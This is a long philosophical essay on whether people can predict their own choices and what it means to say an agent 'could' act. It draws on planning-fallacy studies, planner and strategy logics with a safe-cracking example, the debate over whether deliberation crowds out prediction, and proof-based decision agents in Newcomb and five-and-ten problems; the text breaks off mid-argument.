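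The last of the four adult experiments matters most for self-prediction. If the woman thinks that what she does tonight depends mainly on what she intends, while what her neighbour does depends mainly on what sort of person he is, she will use his record to predict him and her own intentions to predict herself. Pronin and Kugler's comparison does not show that this makes her forecasts worse, because they did not check forecasts against later behaviour, as other researchers have.

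### Predicted and actual completion times

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were writing their final-year theses when they expected to finish. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, and only about 30% finished by the date they had given. They also estimated how long the thesis would take if everything went as well as it possibly could. That estimate averaged 27.4 days, about a week less than their prediction. Their estimate for everything going as badly as it possibly could averaged 48.6 days, which was still about a week less than they took.

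A student's thesis can be late for many reasons, such as illness, a slow supervisor or missing data, so the delay doesn't cleanly measure how far the student fell short of what they could have done. In further experiments in the same paper, people who thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a task talked mostly about their plans for it and seldom about how similar tasks had gone before. When they were asked to recall their earlier record and connect it with the present assignment, their optimism largely disappeared. People who predicted someone else's finishing time tended to be too pessimistic.

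The woman's friend may therefore predict better than she can whether she will get the return done at home, though the friend will probably be slightly too pessimistic.

Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald (1997), in *The Role of Motivated Reasoning in Optimistic Time Predictions*, surveyed Canadian taxpayers and found that they posted their tax forms about a week later than they had predicted. The taxpayers knew how late they had been in previous years but expected this year to be different.

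Koehler and Poon (2006) argue in *Self-Predictions Overweight Strength of Current Intentions* that people who predict their own behaviour rely too much on how strongly they intend it now, and too little on the circumstances that help or hinder them in carrying it out. Giving intention some weight is reasonable, because a firm intention is some evidence that one will act. People give it too much weight when a firmer intention raises their forecast by more than it raises their chance of acting. At six o'clock the woman's intention may be equally strong whether she is going to the library or staying in, because she wants the return filed either way. If she predicted from her intention alone, she would give the two places the same chance of success, and the trip would look like a waste of 10 units.

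### Paying for visits in advance

Students predicting a thesis date have little to lose by being wrong, and some may have named a hopeful date to encourage themselves. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) studied people who had money at stake, using three years of records for 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members could pay a flat monthly fee of over $70 or buy a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. Those who chose the monthly contract went 4.3 times a month on average, paying more than $17 per expected visit. Over the course of their membership, they lost an average of about $600 compared with buying passes.

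At these prices, the monthly contract saves money only for someone who goes more than seven times a month. In a survey separate from the attendance records, respondents expected to go about nine and a half times a month. The contract would save money at that rate, but actual attendance was too low for it to do so. We can't match each respondent's forecast to their own visits, but it is hard to attribute a gap this large to a few unusual respondents.

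Another possible explanation requires no mistaken forecast. A member who knows she is lazy might choose the flat fee so that each further visit costs her nothing and she has one less excuse to skip it. (Economists call such a person sophisticated, as opposed to naive.) This may be true of some members, but it doesn't explain why people who had stopped going typically took more than two months to cancel. It also doesn't explain why members on the monthly contract, who paid extra for the right to leave at any time, were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than those who had committed to a year at the start. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanation is that members were overconfident, either about their future self-control or about how efficiently they would deal with chores such as cancelling.

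The gym is a better match for the woman's evening than the thesis is. Hardly anything stops a healthy member with a paid-up card from going on a given Tuesday except that she would rather not. (Work and family do get in the way, and the attendance records don't say why someone stayed at home.)

### Do forecasts drift towards what people could do?

All of these forecasts were too optimistic, though many of the people involved could probably have achieved the results they predicted. They may have predicted what they could do instead of what they would do. The thesis students come closest to supporting this explanation, because their forecasts were much closer to their best case than to their actual results. However, their best case assumed that "everything went as well as it possibly could", which includes good luck, so it is not quite what a student could do by her own efforts.

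A simpler reading is that forecasts drift towards what people intend. Usually we can't tell the two readings apart, because people seldom intend what they think they can't do. But the woman could do many things tonight that she has no plans to do, such as cleaning the oven or ringing a cousin she dislikes. Being able to clean the oven doesn't lead her to predict that she will. If ability alone raised forecasts, she would expect a much busier evening than anyone does. So intention seems to affect forecasts more than ability does, and ability matters mainly because it lets people form the intention.

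To test this properly, researchers would need to ask each participant when she could finish a task if she kept at it and when she expects to finish it, and record when she does finish. They could then make the task easier for half the participants, without making it more attractive, and see whether the forecasts changed more than the behaviour did.

The experiments on possibility don't support a drift towards ability either. In those, the judgments of what someone could do were the ones that shifted, and they became narrower. Four-year-olds limited what a person could do to what she wanted, and hurried adults limited it to what was sensible and decent. The optimistic forecasts might come from the same habit. If people leave out foolish actions when they quickly picture the evening, they may leave out stopping at eight with half the form blank, and so imagine only finishing it. This would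 explain why recalling past failures helps, since it reminds them of the foolish action. But the hurried adults were judging characters in stories, and Pronin and Kugler found that people readily see bad paths in their own futures, so this connection is only a guess.

Modest optimism about finishing at home would do the woman no harm tonight, whatever its source. Going to the library is worth 70 to her, so she will choose correctly as long as she puts her chance of finishing at home, which is really 0.1, below 0.7. If she puts it above 0.7, she will stay home and give up 60 units of expected value. If she is also overconfident about the library and thinks she is certain to finish there, the trip will look worth 90, and she will make the mistake of staying home only if she puts her chance of finishing at home above 0.9.

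## The formal notion: outcomes an agent can bring about

Four-year-olds and hurried adults let desires and moral concerns affect their judgments of what someone could do. Computer scientists and logicians have definitions of ability that exclude both. They start from a model of the situation and work out which results the agent can bring about in it, however unlikely she is to try.

### A planner's labels

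In the LessWrong post *Possibility and Could-ness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) used one of the earliest kinds of AI program to explain the word "could". He expected someone to object that a machine can't make choices, because it couldn't have done anything else.

The program is a planner. Given a description of the present state, a goal, and a set of actions that each turn one state into another, it looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to the goal. One method is to collect the states it has found a way to reach, starting with only the present state. The planner applies every action to every state in the collection, adds the results, and repeats. Yudkowsky calls the states in the collection "reachable". If the goal is among them, the actions that led to it are a plan.

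Reachability is transitive. Someone who knows how to drive from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, knows a way to drive from San Jose to Berkeley. But the planner has to assume that the agent can perform the basic actions. If you can throw a rock, and a thrown rock will break the window, then you can break the window, but the search doesn't establish that you can throw the rock.

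Suppose a planner searches through the ways the woman's evening at home could go. The form takes four hours, and at the start of each hour she has two possible actions, working for an hour or stopping for the night. The table also gives the chance that she ends up in each state if, as before, she carries on each hour with probability 0.56.

| Round of search | State if she works | Chance | State if she stops | Chance |
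| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | seven o'clock, a quarter filled in | 0.56 | stopped, nothing filled in | 0.44 |
| 2 | eight o'clock, half filled in | 0.31 | stopped, a quarter filled in | 0.25 |
| 3 | nine o'clock, three quarters filled in | 0.18 | stopped, half filled in | 0.14 |
| 4 | ten o'clock, finished | 0.10 | stopped, three quarters filled in | 0.08 |

Including the starting state, nine states are reachable, and "finished" is one of them. The labels don't depend on how likely she is to carry on. If she carried on each hour with probability 0.01, she would finish one time in a hundred million, but the planner would still attach the same nine labels. A power cut at eight would change the labels, because another hour of work would no longer fill in any of the form. Her preferences matter only after the labelling, when the planner compares the reachable states and picks a course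 of action.

Yudkowsky thinks that the human brain runs a search like this without our noticing, and that the feeling "I can do that" is how we experience the label. Even if a program's choice is already determined, to make it the program has to suppose that it takes each action in turn, work out what would follow, and compare the results. All but one of these suppositions will turn out false. So "I could jump off that cliff" can be true even if the speaker's brain makes it physically impossible that he will ever choose to jump. Yudkowsky told a commenter that choosing does not require another choice to have been physically possible.

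He warns that "could" can also express probability. "I could have a heart attack at any time" does not mean the same as "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to". The woman could finish at home in both senses, because the planner labels the finished return as reachable and she has a one in ten chance of reaching it.

His phrase "if I wanted" makes the account similar to the conditional analysis, and Larry's phobia is a problem for it too. If "take a red candy" is among the basic actions, the planner will label the candy reachable no matter how much Larry dreads it.

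### Two objections from readers

Yudkowsky challenged his readers to explain "could" without using words like "able" or "possible". One of them, Joseph Knecht, complained that "reachable" just means "able to be reached". Yudkowsky answered that the word doesn't matter, and suggested "fizzbin" instead. The program marks every basic action "fizzbin", then whatever those actions reliably lead to, and so on. If the goal gets marked, the program outputs the actions that lead to it. To find out what an action leads to, the program sets that action by fiat in its model of causes and effects and calculates the consequences. None of these steps requires believing that the action is physically possible.

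Knecht thought the account still relied on possibility under another name, because the program sorts states into those it is possible to mark and those it isn't. If another search has to explain that possibility, the explanation never ends. If something other than a search explains it, then that is what possibility really is. Another commenter replied that the program simply marks some states and not others.

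This reply seems right about the marking. Someone could work through the four rounds of the tax example and get all nine marks without knowing what they were for. Knecht's complaint is stronger against the list of basic actions. Whoever put "work for an hour" on the list already had a view about what the woman can do, and the search only extends that view to longer sequences of actions. Kearl and Wallace make much the same complaint about recent theories of "can", which take basic abilities for granted.

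The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, also commenting on *Possibility and Could-ness*, objected instead that a real mind never lists most of the things it could do. Most people have never considered jumping off a cliff in a clown suit, but would agree that they could. If "could" depended on which states a search had labelled, a slow program that tried everything would have more choices than a fast one that skipped the useless branches. Aaronson suggested that Yudkowsky talk about the space of states instead of the algorithm that searches it.

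An example in the post suggests a partial answer. Yudkowsky shows three boards, each with 24 squares to cover with 12 dominoes. He colours the squares grey and yellow so that every domino must cover one of each. Two of the boards have unequal numbers of grey and yellow squares, so we know that dominoes can't cover them without trying any arrangement. General beliefs could also show that an outcome is reachable. Someone who knows that she can put on any clothes she owns and walk wherever she likes can label the clown-suit jump reachable as soon as anyone asks about it. But "could" then depends on what a search would find, which is close to Aaronson's proposal.

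Labels can also be mistaken. One commenter pointed out that many accidents happen because people label something physically impossible as reachable. For example, the woman may think she could finish at the library when it is shut for repairs. The label explains why she thinks so, even though she can't finish there.

### What a machine gains from "could"

Anna Salamon, writing later on LessWrong, wanted an account of "could" that would help someone build a machine. She thought AI designers should distrust a concept until they know how to build circuits that compute it, and what those circuits would help an agent do better. She described a class of programs that list the actions they "could" take, estimate the payoff each "would" bring, and take the one with the highest estimate. A programmer can build such a program around any made-up list of actions. Salamon therefore asked which lists are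 useful, and why, given that a deterministic program will only take one of the actions on its list.

Part of her answer is that computing power is limited. A designer with unlimited computing power could work out the best reply to every chess position in advance and store the replies in a table. A designer with less does better to build a program that waits for its opponent's move and compares only the replies to the resulting position. This works as long as the program affects the world only through its moves, and not, for example, through the heat its chips give off.

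By Salamon's standard, the planner's labels may lead the woman to choose badly. If "finish at home" is on her list, it will rank first, and she will stay at home and probably fail to finish. A list with only "stay at home" and "go to the library" leaves out things she could do, but it leads her to the better evening.

Silas Barta, a commenter, objected that Salamon's class excludes nothing. A planet "could" be somewhere else if other bodies had different masses, and it "should" move as gravity dictates, so why isn't a planet a member? A reader of Yudkowsky's post had made a similar joke about his "if I wanted": Mars could be anywhere in its orbit if it wanted to be. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that Thomas Reid, in the eighteenth century, thought people misapply active verbs when they say that the wind blows or the sea rages.)

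Another commenter answered Barta that one has to look inside the system. A planner represents several actions and compares their results, and nothing in a planet does that. Barta himself described a chess program that would fall outside the class because its fixed rules lead straight from the position of the pieces to a move. So the class excludes something, although one participant knew of no way to make its boundary precise.

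### Strategies that work whatever else happens

Logicians avoid Aaronson's problem by defining ability in terms of the strategies that exist, whether or not anyone has found them. The best-known logic of this kind is alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced in 1997 for computer systems whose parts act independently. Jamroga and Ågotnes, in *Constructive Knowledge*, describe its models. Each has a set of agents, a set of states, the actions available to each agent in each state, and a rule that gives the next state once everyone has acted. A strategy specifies what an agent does in every state, so it is a policy without chance. ATL's central formula is ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ, where A is an agent or a group and φ is a result:

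*⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true in a state if and only if A has some strategy such that φ comes about on every path that can follow from that state while A keeps to the strategy.*

Jamroga and Ågotnes give the example of James Bond, who has an infallible plan to win eventually, whatever his enemies do. The planner's reachable states are a special case, with one agent whose actions each have only one possible result.

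At home the woman can carry on or stop at four points, which gives her sixteen strategies. Only one, "carry on every time", ends in a finished return. One is enough for her to count as able to finish under ATL. Her habits don't affect this, because the definition covers every strategy she has, including those she will never follow.

Coalition logic is a simpler relative of ATL that deals with one step at a time. If a step is an hour, the most she can secure at six o'clock is a form that is a quarter filled in by seven.

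The words "on every path" make the definition strict. If the model includes an electricity company that may cut the power at nine, the woman can't finish at home, however rare power cuts are. Likewise, Jones the golfer can't reach the green if a gust of wind might catch the ball. A modeller who wants the definition to count ordinary abilities has to leave unlikely accidents out of the model or put probabilities into the definition.

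### The safe

ATL also ignores what an agent knows, as Jamroga and Ågotnes show with an example about a safe. In the small version, a banker sets the code to 0 or 1 and walks away. A robber then types a number. If it is right, the safe opens, and if it is wrong, the vault door shuts and traps him. He doesn't know the code, and the vault looks the same to him whichever code was set.

A strategy in ATL is any assignment of actions to states, and the two codes make two different states. "Type 0 when the code is 0, and 1 when the code is 1" is therefore a strategy. It always opens the safe, so according to ATL the robber is able to open it. Adding a way to express what agents know doesn't fix this. In the logic that combines ATL with knowledge, the robber even knows that he can open the safe, because a winning strategy exists in each of the states he considers possible.

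The usual fix is to allow only uniform strategies. *Towards the Verification of Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information* (2021) defines these as strategies in which agents "perform the same action whenever they have the same information". This leaves the robber with two ways of typing a number.

| What the robber types | If the code is 0 | If the code is 1 | Uniform? |
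| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| whatever the code is | safe opens | safe opens | no |
| 0 in either case | safe opens | robber trapped | yes |
| 1 in either case | robber trapped | safe opens | yes |

Before the banker sets the code, neither uniform strategy works on every path, so the robber is not able to open the safe.

The repair works less well once the banker has chosen a code. In the larger version of the example, he has set it to 23087 and left, and the robber is standing in front of the safe. "Type 23087, whatever happens" is a uniform strategy, because it prescribes the same action in every state, and in the actual state it opens the safe. The robber knows that some uniform strategy would work, but not which one.

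*Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019) compares three definitions that treat this case differently. The weakest requires only that a uniform strategy exists. A stronger one also requires the agent to know that such a strategy exists, called knowledge *de dicto*. The strongest requires the agent to know which strategy will work, called knowledge *de re*. The robber meets the first two requirements but not the third.

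Other logicians distinguish objective from subjective ability. In *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016), an objective ability requires a strategy that succeeds from the state the agent is actually in, and a subjective ability requires a single strategy that succeeds from every state the agent considers possible. The robber can't rule out any code, so a subjective ability to open the safe would require one number that opens it whatever its code. If he had watched the banker type 23087, he would consider only that code possible and would have the ability in both senses.

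What an agent can bring about also depends on its memory. Suppose the vault let the robber try again after a wrong number. If he remembered his failures, he could work through the codes from 00000 upwards. This would be a uniform strategy, because his information would change with each attempt. Without memory, he would have the same information each time and would have to type the same number every time. The woman whose reference number is in a forgotten drawer can likewise find the letter without knowing where it is, if she is willing to open every drawer in the house.

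The person who finds the strategy need not be the one who carries it out. Jamroga and Ågotnes mention a company that hires consultants to plan its production. It is enough for the consultants to identify a good strategy and for the staff to be able to execute it. The case of a gang of robbers is more complicated, because what the gang can do depends on whether its members can pool their information beforehand or have to coordinate on the spot.

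These refinements make ability much harder to check. With perfect information, a program can check a formula of ATL in time proportional to the formula's length multiplied by the number of transitions in the model. With uniform strategies and perfect memory, the problem is undecidable, which means that no program gives the right answer in every case. Many logicians therefore consider only strategies without memory. Even then, checking can take a very large amount of computation when the model has a compact description, since thirty yes-or-no variables can describe more than a billion states. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for such compact models, checking subjective ability over even a single step belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be far beyond any practical method in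 the worst case. An agent may therefore have an ability, in the logicians' sense, but have no feasible way of finding out.

### Kenny's cards

On accounts like Kratzer's, a sentence saying that someone can do something is true if they do it in at least one suitable possible world. Mandelkern (2024), in *The existential theory and Kenny's challenges*, traces this view to the hope that the logic of possibility would also explain words like "can". Anthony Kenny thought ability was different from possibility, and his best-known example is about a deck of cards.

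If it is possible that a card is red or black, then it is possible that it is red or possible that it is black. This principle holds in even the weakest standard logic of possibility. But *Dynamic Modality in a Possible Worlds Framework* (2012) reports that Kenny said he could pick out on request a card that was either red or black, though he couldn't pick out a red one on request, or a black one. The cards are face down, so any card satisfies the first request, but he needs luck to satisfy either of the others.

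The strategic definition agrees with Kenny because it requires a choice that leads to the outcome on every path, whereas plain possibility requires only one path with that outcome. Suppose a dealer has one red card and one black card, and lays them face down only after Kenny has said "left" or "right". Whichever word he says, he gets a red or black card on every path, but a red card on only some.

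If the dealer laid out the cards before Kenny spoke, the example has the same structure as the safe example. If the red card is on the left, "take the left card" is a uniform strategy that gets him a red card from the state he is actually in, so he has the objective ability to pick one. Kenny's verdict that he lacks the ability requires the subjective notion, since he also considers it possible that the red card is on the right.

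Chaoan He (2021), in *Ability Modals and Distribution over Disjunction*, defends the ordinary logic against Kenny. He argues that claims about ability usually refer to an unstated success rate, and that the resulting ambiguity explains cases like Kenny's. Kenny gets a red-or-black card every time and a red one about half the time, so whether he can pick a red card depends on whether half the time is good enough. But someone on Kenny's side could set the rate at "every time" throughout, and Kenny would then be able to pick a red-or-black card without being able to pick a red one or able to pick a black one.

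Using success rates would at least mean that an agent doesn't lose an ability because of a rare power cut. But success rates, like Jaster's view, don't settle whether the evenings when the woman gives up should count.

### Which obstacles count

The definitions differ mainly in how they treat missing knowledge. In the table, "yes" means that the obstacle can take away the ability.

| Obstacle | Planner's label | Some strategy works (ATL) | A uniform strategy works from the actual state | One strategy works from every state the agent considers possible |
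| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical obstacle | yes, if the planner's model includes it | yes | yes | yes, even if the agent only suspects it |
| Missing skill | yes, if the list of actions reflects it | yes, if the list of actions reflects it | yes | yes |
| Missing knowledge | yes, if it keeps the planner from finding a path | no | sometimes | yes |
| Lack of motivation | no | no | no | no |

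The entries for skill depend on how finely the modeller divides the agent's actions. If "fill in a form in Hungarian" is one action, a woman who reads no Hungarian lacks it. If the actions are single pen strokes, she has all of them, and some sequence of strokes produces a correct form. She then counts as able to fill it in under ATL, though she doesn't know which strokes to make, much as the robber doesn't know the code. Even the third column gives a clear "yes" only with the coarser list of actions, because "make exactly these strokes" is a uniform strategy that works from her current state.

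Motivation affects the result only if the modeller writes it into the list of actions. The modeller could delete "work for an hour" from what the woman can do at eight o'clock, and every definition in the table would then treat her reluctance the same way as a power cut. But if she is still working on the form at eight, she carries on a little more often than not, and the list can't show this because it can only include or exclude an action.

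## Whether an agent can predict the choice it is making

At six o'clock the woman puts her chance of finishing at home at 0.1. According to some philosophers, she can assign probabilities like this to almost anything except the choice she is making. On their view, while she is deciding between home and the library, she can't assign a probability to choosing either one.

### Two versions of the thesis

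The American philosopher Isaac Levi summed up this view as "deliberation crowds out prediction", and the German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defended something close to it in 1977. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak thesis, that a person who is choosing doesn't give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1, from a strong thesis, that she gives them no probabilities at all. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi accepts the strong thesis and restates the weak one as the requirement that each option be a serious possibility for her, which means that nothing she fully believes rules it out.

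The strong thesis does not rule out conditional probabilities. The woman can still assign a probability of 0.1 to finishing if she stays at home and 0.8 if she goes to the library, and she needs no other probabilities to compare the two options.

She can't say how likely she is overall to finish tonight. If she put that at 0.45, she would have to give going to the library a probability of 0.5, because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. Without a probability for her choice, she also lacks one for anything that depends on it. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives the example of choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, when he believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. On the strong thesis, he can't assign a probability to her worrying until he has finished choosing.

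### The betting argument

Levi and Spohn both argue from betting, and assume that the bets a person would accept show how strongly she believes something. A bet has a price, which she pays at the start, and a stake, which she collects if she wins. If she is equally willing to buy or sell a bet on rain that costs 90 and pays 200, her betting rate for rain is 90/200, or 0.45, and that is also her probability for rain.

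Spohn's argument, as Rabinowicz reconstructs it, goes roughly as follows:

1. If a person has a probability for something, it equals her betting rate.
2. Whether a bet on her own present act is worth taking depends on how much she would gain by winning it, whatever the ratio of price to stake.
3. So she has no betting rate for the act.
4. So she has no probability for it.

Hájek's usual example is a diner choosing between red and white wine. Suppose white is worth 4 units more to her than red, and someone offers her a bet that she will order red. Rabinowicz uses two bets, one with a price of 10 and a stake of 15, and one with a price of 4 and a stake of 6. The table gives the value of each combination of wine and bet, counting red without a bet as 0.

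| Order | No bet | Pay 10 to win 15 on red | Pay 4 to win 6 on red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| White | 4 | −6 | 0 |

Both bets have a ratio of two thirds. If they were bets on rain, anyone who thought rain more than two-thirds likely should take both, and anyone who thought it less likely should refuse both. But the diner does best to take the larger bet and order red, which gives her 5, and to refuse the smaller one and order white, which gives her 4. Because the larger bet makes red the better order, her willingness to take it doesn't show how likely she was to order red before anyone offered it.

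Levi's version uses a bet on the wine she prefers:

1. If the diner has probabilities for red and white, they equal her betting rates.
2. When someone offers her a bet on white, she can combine either wine with taking the bet or refusing it.
3. At any price up to the stake, ordering white and taking the bet is at least as good as any other combination. (If she pays 15 to win 15, she still ends up with 4.)
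4. So her betting rate for white is 1, and she is certain that she will order it.
5. By the weak thesis, nothing that she is certain not to do is one of her options.
6. So white is her only option.

If this were right, a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out, because every option would already be rational. Levi finds this unacceptable, and he avoids this conclusion by denying that the diner has probabilities for her options.

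### What the critics reject

Rabinowicz finds an unstated assumption in Spohn's argument. The larger bet is worth taking only if the diner then orders red, so Spohn must assume she is certain that she will. This amounts to assuming she is certain that she will act rationally. But if she were certain of that and could also work out which order was rational, she would know what she was going to order, which is incompatible with the weak thesis.

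The argument still works even if she thinks only that she would probably take the bet and then order red. The offer then raises her probability for red, so her response can't measure what that probability was before the offer. Rabinowicz accepts this and agrees that people have no ordinary betting rates for the acts they are choosing between, but he rejects the premise that a probability has to equal a betting rate.

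Hájek rejects the same premise. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, because he does so every night. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would be much less confident, because he can picture himself at five in the morning pounding the pillow. The bet would affect his chance of falling asleep, but that is no reason to deny that he had a probability before it was offered. This example seems to refute the premise as a general rule.

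Rabinowicz also suggests connecting probabilities for present options with a less usual kind of bet. Suppose the diner agrees to a bet on red with a stake of 15, and the other party will decide later whether she buys or sells it. She has no idea which it will be, so the agreement gives her no motive to order either wine. If her probability for red is 0.4, buying the bet is worth 6 (0.4 × 15) minus the price, and selling it is worth the price minus 6. At a price of 6, both are worth 0. At any other price, one of them is worth less than 0, so someone who judges an agreement by its worst expected result will accept only at 6. Dividing that price by the stake gives her probability of 0.4. Rabinowicz admits that hardly anyone is so completely uncertain about which side of a bet she will get, and that other rules for choosing under uncertainty, including Levi's own, give a different result.

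He objects to Levi's version because wanting a combination doesn't mean wanting each part of it. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but he won't be willing to accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Similarly, the diner may be willing to order white and bet on it, but unwilling to pay 15 for the bet if she has any doubt that she will order white.

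Levi replies that there is no room for this doubt, because ordering white with the bet is one of her options and she must be sure that she would carry out any option she chose. If she considers the bet apart from the choice of wine, she has stopped deliberating about the wine, and Levi does not object to her then having probabilities for which wine she will order.

Hájek also objects to two other steps in Levi's argument. A rational person need not be certain that she will choose rationally, since her evidence about herself is never that good. Even if she were certain, she might need time to work out which choice is rational, and the other choices would remain serious possibilities until then.

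His other objection is to Levi's use of "available". Someone who is certain that she will order red is still able to order white, so white is available to her in the ordinary sense. Levi counts an option as available only if it is compatible with what the agent fully believes. On Levi's account, a person can lose an option by becoming certain that she won't take it, even if her skill and circumstances stay the same. None of the formal definitions of ability above has this consequence, and neither does the everyday use of "could".

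The philosopher James Joyce also rejects the betting premise, but his main point is about evidence. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), he argues that a person's beliefs about what she is about to do are closely tied to the immediate causes of her doing it, so she can create evidence that outweighs any earlier evidence about how she would act. If the woman has stayed at home most evenings, an observer should expect her to stay in tonight. But once she decides on the library, her decision is better evidence than her record, and she has it before anyone else does. Joyce concludes that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions.

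### Whether such probabilities would be any use

In his reply, Levi defends a weaker claim than his slogan. He says his argument always assumed that probabilities match betting rates. He allows that the diner could assign red and white some other kind of probability without contradicting herself, but he thinks it would be useless to her.

Spohn, too, had argued that a person chooses the act she likes best, and that how much she likes it depends on what she expects to follow from it, not on how likely she is to do it. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, point out that Joyce agrees at least that it is a mistake to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should do it."

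One can accept all this and still think that the woman has such probabilities. Hájek borrows an example from the philosopher Edward Elliott, who notes that a person's preference about rain plays no part in her choices either, because she can't affect the weather, yet nobody concludes that she has no such preference.

Rabinowicz thinks that it may even help an agent to have probabilities for her own options. If an option looks poor and she is unlikely to take it anyway, she can spend less time thinking about it. Her leanings can also be evidence about the world. In a well-known puzzle, Death, who is good at predicting where people will go, waits for a traveller in one of two cities. The more the traveller leans towards one city, the more likely it is that Death is waiting there, and the better the other city looks. Her changing probabilities explain why she can't settle. The philosopher Brian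 Skyrms built a model of deliberation on such changes. An agent starts with a probability for each option, raises the probabilities of the options that look better than her present mixture, and repeats this until the probabilities stop changing.

Spohn has answered that decision theory was meant to explain which option is best, not how people make up their minds. If so, both sides could be right. The woman can compare the library with home without assigning a probability to going to the library, but she might still have one, and someone modeling her hesitation might need it.

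### Updating and transparency

Liu and Price defend the strong thesis without the betting argument. They answer an objection, raised by both Hájek and Rabinowicz, that the thesis requires probabilities to vanish when deliberation begins and reappear when it ends, although no new evidence has come in.

Liu and Price consider this kind of gap in a person's opinions harmless and common. Until lunch, Miss Marple is 75% confident that the butler did it. At lunch she learns something relevant, and she spends the afternoon walking in the garden to think it over. While she walks, it would be misleading to say she is 75% confident, but she has no other level of confidence yet. She is between opinions, as a satellite navigation system is between routes while it recalculates. Liu and Price treat deliberation as another kind of updating, in which a person updates her view of what she will do.

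This is a good answer to the complaint that gaps are strange, but a less persuasive reason to think the gap is complete. While deciding, Hájek's diner can surely judge that she is more likely to order red wine than red wine followed by port, and much less likely to order a shot of petrol. Liu and Price accept that a model of her mind could include such estimates, and that these could even be called credences. They think much of the dispute is about the word "credence".

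Liu and Price take their deeper reason from the philosopher Richard Moran. When someone asks a person whether she believes it will rain, she thinks about the weather, not her own psychology. Moran calls such questions transparent, and he thinks questions about one's present actions are transparent too. Liu and Price imagine a guest at a bed and breakfast whose landlady asks each morning whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. He answers the first question by deciding, and if he says yes and leaves the toast, she can charge him for it. He answers the second by forecasting, and he is always wrong. Finally she asks, with some sarcasm, whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast today. He can answer the added question only by going back to deciding.

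A person can sometimes predict what she will do without deciding anything. In an example from *Prediction and Decision* (2026), neuroscientists implant a chip that controls a volunteer's thoughts and tell her that they plan to send her for a walk at lunchtime. She predicts the walk from what they have told her. If she were deciding whether to go for a walk, she would also form a belief about what she will do at lunchtime, but she would base it on her reasons for walking.

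Liu and Price's argument depends on thinking of an agent as someone who takes responsibility for what she decides. They allow that a phone in the guest's pocket could predict his order while he is still deciding. If someone insists on counting the guest and his phone as one agent, Liu and Price concede that the thesis doesn't hold for that agent.

### An agent that can read its own program

A computer program can contain a complete copy of its own code and still may not always be able to work out what it is going to do. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the thesis that if an agent is free to choose, even full information about the agent and its situation may not be enough to predict its action, although it decides without randomness. A simple case is a program that reads a prediction of its next move and then does the opposite. An observer can predict the program perfectly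 if they keep the prediction to themselves, but any prediction the program reads will be wrong.

The LessWrong post *What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes a program that knows its own code and still compares several actions. It is meant to make Yudkowsky's account of "could" exact. There are two programs, called world() and agent(). The world program runs the agent program to find out what it does, and then returns a number for how good the result is. The agent program has the code of both. It works in three steps:

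1. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if agent() = A, then world() = U".
2. It finds the statement with the highest U.
3. It returns the A in that statement.

The post applies this to Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. An agent can take only a closed box, or both that box and an open one containing 1,000. A predictor has put 1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. In the post's version, the agent returns 1 to take one box and 2 to take both. The world program runs the agent once to determine whether the closed box is filled and again to determine what the agent takes, so the prediction is always right.

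Two statements are easy to prove from the world's code. If agent() = 1, the closed box is full and the agent leaves the open one, so world() = 1,000,000. If agent() = 2, the closed box is empty and the agent gets only what is in the open one, so world() = 1,000. The program returns 1 because 1,000,000 is higher.

The program returns 1, so "agent() = 2" is as certainly false as any mistake in arithmetic. In the logic of these proofs, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so "if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000,000,000" is also true. If the program found a proof of that statement, it would take both boxes and receive 1,000.

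The agent won't find such a proof, provided that its axioms prove only true statements. If it did, the highest figure on its list would be a billion or more, and it would return the matching action. That would make the "if" part of the statement for that figure true, so the world would have to yield an amount that it never yields. The axioms would then have proved something false.

The program can't use the same reasoning to conclude that it will return 1, so it doesn't lose its sense that it could return 2. The reasoning depends on the axioms being consistent, and as a commenter on the post noted, the program can't prove this from those axioms. A proof that it returns 1 does exist, because a complete record of its run would be one, but that proof includes the whole search and so is too long for the search to find. The program therefore has perfect information about itself and still can't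 establish what it will do before it has done it. This resembles Levi's weak thesis, but it is a result about proof and doesn't address whether the program could give its own actions probabilities between 0 and 1.

### Five dollars or ten

A small change to the program makes it fail at a much easier task. *Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) describes the failure in its discussion of agents that are part of the world they reason about. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it keeps whichever it takes. The agent searches for a proof of two statements, "if I take 5, I get x" and "if I take 10, I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes 5. Otherwise it takes 10.

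The agent ought to take 10. But consider the sentence S, "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0". The agent can reason about S as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of S.
2. Then my search will find it, and because 5 is more than 0, I will take 5.
3. If I take 5, I get 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. If I take 5, I don't take 10. The second half of S then has a false "if" part, which makes it true.
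5. So if there is a proof of S, S is true.

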